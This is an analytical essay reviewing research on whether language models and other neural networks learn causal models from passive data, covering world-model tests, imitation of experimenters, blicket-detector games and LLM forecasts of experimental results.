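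All three taxi networks almost always produced turns that exist, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97 per cent of new cases. The researchers then added detours by giving each turn the network produced a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with another legal one. After a detour, the network had to complete the route from its new position.

| Training data | Same position treated alike | Valid route or game despite detours |
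|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest routes allowing for traffic | 5% | 3% |
| Random taxi routes | 50% | 100% |
| Othello championships | 0% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 98% | 97% |

A detour is an intervention. The networks trained on sensible drivers and expert players failed because their data contained few examples of what follows an unusual move. Ortega and colleagues' expert, who always opens the box with the prize, leaves the same gap in the data, which random behaviour fills.

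The random datasets were also much larger, which could explain some of the difference. For example, there were 91 million random taxi routes and only 2.9 million shortest routes. But the network trained on 31 million traffic routes did no better than the one trained on the shortest routes, even though it also had many more parameters. The variety of actions therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

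Even the network trained on random routes didn't have a correct map. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They also added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those was much closer to the real Manhattan. Random mistakes alone therefore don't explain the errors in the network's map.

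Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on ordinary text, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, its judgements of further statements were consistent for only 21 per cent of the pairs. The test is strict, since a single inconsistency failed a pair, and newer models may do much better. Still, the result shows that a model can solve every single-solution puzzle without consistently tracking which arrangements the clues allow.

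Ordinary text resembles both kinds of taxi data. A manual describes the right way to do a repair, while many posts on a help forum describe repairs done differently. If the expert data fail mainly because they contain so few mistakes, a language model may learn more about the effects of actions from the forum than from the manual. Filtering such posts out of training text as low quality could then worsen a model's causal knowledge.

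### Orbits without gravity

In the taxi and Othello experiments, a network could fail because it had not seen enough unusual actions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a problem with no actions. They simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer of 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

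Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, but it was Newton who explained them by a force. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

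The test is a little unfair because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network that sees only positions has little chance to learn the mass that the force formula requires. Asking for the planet's acceleration would have been fairer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions.

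Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained several kinds of network on Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, who showed that a network used its internal board to choose legal moves, because a network can use a model for the task it was trained on without applying it to a new task.

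These results count against Sutskever's idea that predicting data well drives a model to learn the laws behind that data. The orbit network predicted almost perfectly but behaved as though it had a collection of rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues tested this by checking what the network learned easily from a few new examples. This is a sensible standard, since people value Newton's law for the new problems it helps them solve.

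A language model has a large advantage over the orbit network because its training text states Newton's law, explains the symbols and applies the formula to thousands of textbook problems. The model therefore doesn't have to discover gravity from coordinates, but it may or may not use the law when given only coordinates. One could test this by training two networks on the same simulated planets, adding written explanations of the forces to the training data of only one, and comparing the formulas that their predictions imply.

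## Can a model trained only on records learn to run experiments?

A laboratory report gives a result and the steps the experimenters took to get it. The result is about one subject, such as cocoa's effect on memory, but the steps could work on many others. Someone who had read a thousand such reports might know how to investigate a machine that none of them describes, as long as she could experiment on it.

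In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether neural networks can learn to run experiments from records alone. They trained most of the networks to imitate records of an expert's experiments, then had them run their own experiments on new systems.

### Copying the steps

Their argument that this is possible in principle is short. Suppose an expert deals with many systems, each with variables X1 to Xn, and keeps a log. In each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn and notes what else changes:

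do(X1 = x1), do(X2 = x2), …, do(Xn = xn).

The expert then receives a goal, such as making X3 as large as possible, and takes whatever action the results show to be best.

The first part is the same list of actions in every system, so a network can learn it like a recipe. Once the network has followed the recipe in a new system, it has the information that the expert would have had, and choosing the best action from known results is the kind of thing that imitation can teach. The causal hierarchy theorem is no obstacle, because the network now has interventional data that it collected itself. (If some effects need two variables to change together, the recipe has to include pairs as well.)

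The expert in Ortega and colleagues' two-box game misled its imitators because it knew where the prize was and the log didn't include that information. Here the expert starts with no such knowledge, and the log contains everything it learns.

A network might not carry out the steps properly in an unfamiliar system, or it might carry them out and then misinterpret results unlike any in the log.

### When D affects E for the first time

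In the main test, each system had five variables, A to E, with new causal links and new strengths every time. The network explored for five steps, setting one variable to 4 or −4 at each. It then had to make a named variable as large as possible.

In the training systems, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test systems, E depended mainly on D, and the goal was to raise E. The best variable to change was sometimes D and sometimes a variable that acted through D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so what it had learned about A and B didn't automatically carry over to D and E.

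The trained network came close to the best possible score, whereas a network that had only memorised which variables affect which would not have intervened on D.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether simpler rules could explain this. One rule repeats whichever action gave the goal variable its highest value during exploration. Another picks the action that changed the goal variable most, and reverses it if the change was downward. Two more rules use only correlations. The network's choices agreed with the expert's more often than any of these rules did.

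The first two rules can fail, as an invented example shows. These systems shrink any negative value of a variable to a fifth of its size. Suppose E is 1.5 × A + 0.9 × B before any such shrinking, with no randomness. The network tries A = −4, which gives E = −1.2, and B = 4, which gives E = 3.6. Both rules then choose B = 4, although A = 4 would give E = 6. To work that out, a learner has to combine the two results with what it knows about how such systems behave.

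The network needed varied records to do well on new causal graphs. The training systems had 1,277 different graphs. With only 428, the network did less well, and with 195 it did poorly. This agrees with the results on chains of causes and on taxi routes, where networks trained on narrow data also learned rules that failed elsewhere.

A second test had ten variables, but only five mattered in any one system, and a signal indicated which five. The expert in the log experimented only on those, and the researchers kept some of the 252 possible combinations out of the training data. Given a new combination, the network soon learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, and it then used the results successfully. This is a simple kind of adaptation, because the network did not have to work out which variables were worth testing, which is often the difficult part for a scientist.

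### Knowing how to find out

These experiments support the claim that a learner can use records alone to acquire a strategy for finding causes, but they give no support to the claim that it can know the causes in a new system without anybody intervening on that system.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the second claim by preventing networks from experimenting, both in training and at test. Some networks had no exploration phase, and others could only watch the variables change on their own. The networks that watched did better than those with no exploration phase, but both groups did much worse than the networks that could intervene.

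A model trained only on records is like a reader of medical journals considering a new drug. She can learn from old trials to assign the drug at random and compare the groups, but she won't know whether it works until someone runs the trial. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what she can conclude about the drug from observational data, but not what she can learn about running trials.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, seem to blur the two claims. In their method, a program asks a language model questions such as whether V3 would change if somebody set V1, and uses the answers to choose between causal graphs. They prove that the method finds the right graph quickly if the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time. But nobody sets V1 or collects new data, and the model answers from the same list of correlations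 it started with.

Their own example compares a chain, V1 → V2 → V3, with a common cause, V1 ← V2 → V3. They say the model can distinguish the two by predicting what setting V1 would do. But both graphs fit the same correlations, as in the ambiguous questions of Corr2Cause, so a model can't predict this from the correlations alone. By assuming that the model's answer is usually right, they assume it already has the information that an experiment would have supplied. A model might have that information if the variables had familiar names, but then it would be using what it had read about them.

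### What explanations add to records

The other experiments used objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each game, the player earns a reward for choosing the object that is unique in one of these properties, but isn't told which property counts. To find out, the player can use a magic wand to change a property of one object, such as its colour, then choose that object and see whether a reward follows.

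The networks played from images, again after imitating an expert. During training they also had to predict a written explanation of what had just happened, for instance that shape was the property that mattered and this object was the only square one. Networks trained without the explanations learned much less easily.

In another version of the game, the researchers made the rewarded object always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the three properties were perfectly confounded in the records. In later tests where no single object was unique in all three, networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape still chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

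So the explanations resolved an ambiguity in the records, much as the variable W did in the meta SCM of Zečević and colleagues. But the researchers could steer the networks' choices by changing the explanation, so a false one would presumably have worked just as well. A learner that relies on explanations to resolve confounding therefore depends on whoever wrote them to be right.

### Chinchilla and the magic wand

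Lampinen and colleagues then tried the game on Chinchilla, a base language model with 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning cannot explain what it did, because base models are not trained that way. They described the objects in words and put four complete games in the prompt. In one game, a player turns one of three white striped squares pink, chooses it, gets no reward and concludes that colour doesn't matter. After testing all three properties, the player has to choose among three objects, each unique in a different property.

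Only two of the three properties mattered in the four examples, and Chinchilla then had to play a game in which the third mattered. If the examples included explanations and written reasoning, it could still choose correctly, whichever property the researchers had held back. Without them, it chose correctly in some of the games about familiar properties but did not generalise to the new one. When a fourth object unexpectedly appeared in the final choice, the model still did far better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

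The prompts gave Chinchilla a lot of help. The researchers sampled ten possible prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on 20 practice games, though these games involved only the familiar properties. The player in the examples also tested colour, shape and texture in the same order every time. In a variation, the player stopped testing as soon as it got a reward. When texture was the property held back, no example then contained more than one failed test, and Chinchilla did far worse on games about texture.

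This suggests that the model was copying a routine for experimenting rather than designing experiments. Its use of the results is more impressive, because no example ended with the conclusion it had to reach. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining on text can teach a model to draw an unfamiliar conclusion from a test, but weak evidence that it can teach a model which test to run.

Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust causal strategies than models that learn only passively. They point out that a learner who sees only an expert's good moves gets no practice in recovering from bad ones. Their systems were small, had no feedback loops and allowed few actions. They also note that in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), by Eliza Kosoy and colleagues, a network that learned by imitation performed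 poorly on a task psychologists designed for children.

### Which objects are blickets?

That task is the *blicket detector*, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. The machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look like any other objects, so people can identify them only by testing objects on the machine. Psychologists mostly use either a disjunctive rule, under which any one blicket switches the machine on, or a conjunctive rule, under which all the blickets must be on it together.

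The task is suitable for testing what a model trained on text can discover, because the model can't have read which objects are blickets in the next game. It may well have read about blicket detectors, though, and this could help it choose sensible tests.

Neither rule is harder for someone who experiments well. Suppose two of four objects are blickets. If one blicket is enough, testing each object alone identifies them in four tests. If both are needed, those four tests all fail, but the experimenter can then test three objects at a time, leaving out a different one each time. The light stays off exactly when the missing object is a blicket. So eight tests are enough even for someone who doesn't know the rule. People who test only single objects, expecting one to work, won't find the blickets under the second rule.

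In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could move one object on or off the machine at each step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say whether each object was a blicket. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and several smaller models.

The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when both blickets were needed than when one was enough. A program that always took the most informative next step identified the blickets every time, in a similar number of steps under both rules. R1 and Gemma 3 sometimes ruled out possibilities more slowly than a program that moved objects at random.

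The most informative test is the one expected to rule out the most explanations. With eight objects there are 512 explanations, one for each possible set of blickets under each rule. If a test reduces the number of explanations that fit from N to M, it yields log₂(N/M) bits of information, so halving the number yields one bit. GX-Chen and colleagues compared different models, prompts and rules in the eight-object game and found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the information a model had collected and its accuracy. The number of different combinations it had tried correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at 0.33.

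Poor experiments explained only part of the models' errors. They answered better under the conjunctive rule when they had the records of the program that experimented well, but only R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse when both blickets were needed, even with conclusive evidence.

### Any one will do

The models seemed to start out preferring explanations in which a single object is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues compared this preference with people's by repeating an earlier experiment on children and adults. The players first see a machine light up only when two particular objects are on it together. Then they see the same machine with new objects, A, B and C. A does nothing by itself on three attempts, and B does nothing by itself either. A and C together switch the machine on, but the players never see C tried alone.

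If the machine needs two blickets, as it did before, then A and C are both blickets, but if one is enough, only C is. Four-year-olds in the earlier study tended to use what they had seen and say that A was a blicket. Adults tended not to, and most of the language models answered like the adults.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models inherited this bias from text written by adults. That is plausible, but the resemblance between the models and adults doesn't establish it. Single causes may be more common in the world, so any learner with enough experience might come to expect them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how often the training text describes causes that work only in combination.

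The bias was also easy to reduce. The researchers had a model list many different explanations, treat them all as equally likely, and choose steps that would eliminate as many as possible. When the list was long enough, GPT-4o's disadvantage under the conjunctive rule disappeared in the game with eight objects, so the model evidently had an ability that it didn't use by default.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies a related habit, *confirmation bias*, the tendency to run tests one expects to succeed. After each guess, a model can test a set of objects that fits the guess or one that doesn't, and the paper measures the ratio of the two. Suppose a model guesses that C is the only blicket. Testing C together with A would light the machine whether or not A is needed, so the model would learn nothing about A, but testing C alone could prove the guess wrong.

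### GPT-5 against 306 people

Later models have improved on this task. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave six models and a group of adults the same game with four objects, two of which worked the machine. They called these objects "nexioms" to make the task less familiar. Each player decided what to test and when to stop, then had to name exactly which objects worked the machine and pick the right rule.

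| Found both the objects and the rule | One object is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

The task was still harder for all six models, and for people, when both objects were needed. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under this rule, and in the games they solved, it used 10.4 tests on average while people used 11.2. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remained below the top human players, but they define those players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

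The models' results are less certain than 24 independent games per rule would make them. Under each rule, a model played six different games four times each, on a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. Four objects also give only 15 combinations to try, so ten tests can cover most of them, and a player can succeed without being good at choosing experiments.

The other 204 people in the study didn't choose the tests whose results they saw. Half of them watched a record of another player's tests and results. Under the harder rule, 45 per cent of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of the players who had chosen the tests, though both groups had the same evidence. The other half proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12 per cent of them identified the right objects.

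People evidently learn more from experiments they choose themselves, probably because they choose tests that bear on their own questions. This is a reason to expect reading about experiments to teach less than doing them. But nearly half of the observers succeeded, so the difference is one of degree. For the language models of 2025, reading could even teach more, since GX-Chen's models did better with a good experimenter's records than with their own.

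### Larger systems

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses up to five objects and reports that all its agents were right in every run when one blicket was enough to activate the detector. That version of the task no longer separates good experimenters from bad ones. *CausaLab* (2026) uses a harder system. It draws a new hidden SCM for each episode and gives the model records to study and a limited number of interventions. Because the causal relations are new each time, a causal parrot could not succeed by repeating relations from its training text.

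*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose interventions in systems of up to 30 variables. At each step, the model proposes four interventions in text, such as "do(X2 = 1.3)", and a separate program uses the results to estimate the system's equations. In a system of five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method of choosing experiments. Equations for variables with several causes are the hardest to estimate, and the model learned to concentrate its interventions on those causes.

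*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* shows that a language model can become a good experimenter, but not that it can do so by reading. The method trains the model on the outcomes of its own proposals and gives it the causal graph in advance. To rank the model's four proposals, it runs all of them in the simulated system but counts only the one it keeps. Someone using the method in a real laboratory would have to run all four experiments.

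### Passing on knowledge and finding it

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that language models transmit knowledge that people already have, whereas children look for new truths. On this view, a language model is like writing or a library, which is very useful for passing on discoveries but does not make them. Children make discoveries by acting on the world and revising their theories when something unexpected happens.

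This seems right as a description of pretraining, and the 2025 blicket results also fit it quite well. The models leaned towards the explanations that adults favour, even after seeing evidence against them. They also explored less when one blicket was enough. According to GX-Chen's analysis of the data, the four-year-olds in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) explored about equally whether or not one was enough.

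People can pass on methods for finding new truths, as well as truths they already know. Science students learn from books and teachers how to run a controlled experiment, and then discover things their teachers didn't know. Lampinen's networks did this on a very small scale. They learned to experiment entirely by imitation, then experimented on a new system and found that D affects E, which was false in every system in their training data.

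Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik could reply that the researchers did the important part of the seeking. In all these tests, someone else chose the question, listed the variables and supplied the machine. But the children were also given a machine and asked to work out how to make it go. Accuracy at identifying blickets can't measure whether a model would notice an odd machine and wonder about it without being prompted.

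Yiu and Gopnik are also among the researchers who tested GPT-5, and its score is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only transmit existing knowledge. Nobody had written down which two of the four objects would work the machine, and GPT-5 usually found them by running its own tests. It may not have learned to do this from reading, because it had extensive post-training and may have practised similar tasks. Chinchilla had no such practice, but it followed a routine spelled out in its prompt. A base model that found two blickets among eight objects, with no worked examples to copy, would be much better evidence that reading is enough.

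## Can models predict experiments whose results they have not read?

A language model whose training text ended a month before the COSMOS-Mind trial's finding on cocoa extract and cognition was published could have read about the trial's design and earlier studies of cocoa, but not the result. To forecast the result, the model would have had to estimate P(cognition | do(cocoa extract)) from other text.

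Forecasting the results of unread experiments is a fairly direct test of what a model can learn from reading. The result of a randomised trial is a fact about an intervention, and a causal parrot cannot repeat a result that was not in its training text. CLadder's questions supply the premises, but here they are scattered through the training text, so to forecast well a model must both know the facts and draw conclusions from them. One correct forecast would prove little, but researchers have now compared models' forecasts with the results of many experiments.

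### An artificial sample of Americans

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask them all the same questions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments from the United States for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). All were preregistered and used nationally representative samples, and together they included 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants.

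The researchers had GPT-4 answer as invented participants instead of asking it how large each effect would be. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, they gave it the study design, the answer scale and a participant profile that included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and world view. The forecast effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions. For example, if the average rating of a policy was 62 out of 100 among invented participants who had read a message and 56 among those who had not, the forecast effect was 6 points.

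The correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.85, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as equal to or better than human forecasters' accuracy. The version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), has slightly different numbers of effects and participants and claims only that GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts. It also reports that the correlation remained high for studies not published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 therefore can't have made those forecasts by recalling the results.

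The researchers also tried 15 megastudies with 606 effects, where the correlation was lower but still comparable to that of pooled experts. A megastudy tests many interventions side by side, usually on the same outcome. When the outcome is the same, knowing that opinions on an obscure tax are easier to shift than opinions on abortion doesn't help a forecaster. That kind of knowledge may have contributed to the earlier correlation of 0.85.

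### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4 also overstated the effects, by a factor of about two according to taz, which reports the same pattern in human forecasts. An invented example with five messages shows how predictions can overstate effects and still correlate highly with them.

| Message | Measured effect (points) | Forecast | Forecast halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
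| C | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Average error | | 3 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the forecasts and the measured effects is 0.86, even though the forecasts average 6 points and the effects average 3. Correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together, so doubling every forecast would not change it. The forecasts are off by 3 points on average, which is no better than forecasting zero effect for every message. Forecasting 3 points for every message would reduce the average error to 1.2 points, even though it ignores how the messages differ.

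Halving the forecasts reduces the average error to 0.8, but a forecaster can only know to halve them after comparing earlier forecasts with measured effects. Uncorrected forecasts are good enough for choosing which message to try first, but poor for deciding whether a message is worth its cost. They show that the model has learned something about which interventions have larger effects, but an accurate causal model would also predict the size of those effects correctly.

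Simulated people can seem realistic even when the predicted treatment effects are wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as accurate as two regressions fitted to real answers, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

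Li and Ji then gave the models examples of answers from similar real people. This brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones for all three models, but made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. The forecasts were less accurate for people's actions than for their beliefs or their support for policies. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, apparently because the model predicted what people would do from what they would say.

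The models did badly even though the results of this experiment were already public and recall might have helped them. However, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap models even when they were new.

### Choosing between two results

In other tests, the model only has to choose between two results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, a test made of 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair contains an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and a version that experts changed to give a different result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". Models chose the real abstract 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. Accuracy rose only to 66.2 per cent for the fifth of human answers with the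 highest self-rated expertise.

The researchers did not ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated each abstract's perplexity, which measures how surprising its words are to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it).

The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Base models did better than versions post-trained for conversation, so pretraining on text alone was enough for a high score.

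To check for memorisation, Luo and colleagues looked for passages that a model predicts easily but an ordinary compression program cannot shrink much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, when the researchers knew a model's training text, papers in it gave much the same results on this check as papers outside it. They take this as a sign that models store general patterns from papers they encounter once, but it also means the check could easily miss a paper the model had read. In a better check, they trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test items, and it also beat the experts.

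So the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, but choosing between abstracts is still weaker evidence than estimating an effect. One of the two options is the true result, and often the model only has to get the direction right. Many neuroscience abstracts describe which brain regions are active rather than the effects of an intervention, so a model may be able to choose correctly without knowing anything about interventions.

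A subtler problem is also that scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening sentences tend to lead up to the ending. A reader who knew a lot about abstracts but nothing about the brain might notice which ending fits. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered passages, without the rest of the abstract. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models had been combining the result with the background and methods, but they would also have done worse if they had been matching the ending to the introduction.

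*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excel at BrainBench. This shows that the task doesn't require a model to reason forward from an experiment to its result. The finding is still compatible with models having learned how methods and results go together, because a model can calculate the probability of a whole abstract from either end and could use that knowledge in both directions.

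In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) call the BrainBench task easy, noting that a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters scores above 80 per cent. In their own test, a model is given descriptions of two ideas for improving an AI system, with all results removed, and has to predict which did better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after June 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1.

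GPT-4.1 was right on about 52 per cent of pairs. After training on 6,000 older pairs and their outcomes, which is still passive learning, it was right on 77 per cent. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45 to 54 per cent, so GPT-4.1's improvement must also have depended on something GPT-3.5 lacked, perhaps better reasoning or more recent knowledge. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five experts got 22.

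Wen and colleagues say that models without the extra training do no better than guessing. This is a little unfair, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong. Under that rule, independent random guesses would get only about a quarter of the pairs right. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), much smaller models can match or beat frontier models at such comparisons after similar training.

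### Estimating effects after the cutoff

The strongest positive evidence comes from economics. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker results on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked for a numerical forecast of the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and she scored their forecasts against papers whose results first appeared after each model's cutoff.

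For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between individuals on the outcome. But many effects in economics are small, so a small error might not mean much. The table compares the models with two simple forecasts made without the plans, one that is always zero and one that is always the average effect in the remaining papers.

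| Mean squared error | All effects | Effects with known sampling error, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

The last column allows for the imprecision of measuring effects in a limited number of participants. By that measure, Astra's error is less than half that of either simple forecaster. Astra also exaggerated the size of effects much less than GPT-4 did. When Astra forecast an effect one unit larger, the measured effect was 0.86 units larger on average. That figure would be 0.5 for a forecaster that predicted twice the true size of every effect.

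Vivalt also reports that the models' ranges were roughly calibrated, with about 80 per cent of results falling within the ranges meant to contain 80 per cent. The main weakness is the small sample of 21 papers, in which a few with large errors drive the average. Astra also had extensive post-training, so its success can't be credited entirely to reading.

The results from the natural sciences are much worse. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions based on experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. The models got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and experts in the relevant fields got about 20 per cent. Forty per cent of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got all the others wrong would score roughly 10 to 13 per cent.

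The experts could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they thought unanswerable without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on questions they thought very answerable. The models' own ratings were barely related to their accuracy. The models still did better on the questions that experts rated as predictable, so they had some of the same knowledge but could not tell when it applied.

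These results are compatible with Vivalt's. SciPredict tested older models, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the newest. It also gave no credit for a numerical answer just outside the accepted range, while a slightly wrong economic forecast counts as a small error. The questions also differ, because most economic interventions change people's behaviour a little, whereas a chemist may need to know which of several compounds will form.

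### New experiments that resemble old ones

The successful forecasts could just repeat the results of similar experiments. If fifty trials have found that reminder letters raise tax payments slightly, forecasting the fifty-first doesn't require a causal model. Testing models on experiments from after their training cutoff doesn't rule this out, as with the questions about 2024 news.

One way to rule out that the model is only drawing on similar earlier trials is to average the results of the most similar ones for each new trial and see whether the model predicts better. Vivalt ran a partial version of this test. In an older collection covering 47 combinations of intervention and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, she left out one study at a time and forecast it from the others. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, compared with 0.053 for Astra on a different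 set of studies. This suggests that close precedents are a rather poor guide, but she warns that the two sets are not directly comparable. Running both methods on the same new trials would be more convincing.

Resemblance between experiments can be a sound basis for prediction when it is causally relevant, such as when two drugs block the same receptor. A similarity between the drugs' names may not be relevant. A tester can find out which kind of resemblance a model relies on by changing one causally important detail in the description of an experiment and leaving the rest unchanged.

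Li and Ji rewrote three of their climate interventions to argue less strongly or in the opposite direction. Reversing a message about scientific consensus lowered the models' estimate of its effect on belief by about 4.5 points, as one would expect if they had taken the content into account. But removing the same message's persuasive force raised their estimate of its effect on action by 3.5 points, which does not fit the change in content. These small models therefore did more than match the general type of experiment when predicting beliefs, but may not have done so when predicting behaviour.

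### Results that journals print

Another sceptical explanation is that models predict what gets published rather than what happens. A model that had learned which results journals tend to publish would score well on published experiments even if it was wrong about unpublished ones. This might also help explain why GPT-4 overstated effects, since larger effects are more likely to be published. People who based their forecasts on the same journals would make the same mistake.

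BrainBench has no protection against this, because every correct answer in it is a published result. Vivalt's trials all have public papers too, although researchers registered the trials in advance and the forecasts covered secondary as well as main outcomes. Hewitt and colleagues' archive is better because it includes experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training text ended, but some of those may have been waiting for publication. Megastudies offer more protection, since researchers normally report all the interventions together, including those that failed. GPT-4's lower correlation on megastudies fits the sceptical explanation, but megastudies may also just be harder to forecast.

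Wen and colleagues came closest to removing the filter. They used 35 ideas from an earlier project whose researchers had carried out every idea but had not released the results. Excluding ties, their system correctly predicted 21 of 33 comparisons between an idea and its baseline. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. The system could also have beaten chance by knowing only how often new ideas outperform their baselines.

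Trial registers make a larger test possible. Researchers could record a model's forecast when a trial is registered, then collect the result from the investigators whether or not they publish it. They could also select trials of treatments that looked beneficial in observational data. If such a treatment failed under random assignment, neither the observed correlation nor a tendency to predict positive results could explain a model's correct forecast of the failure.
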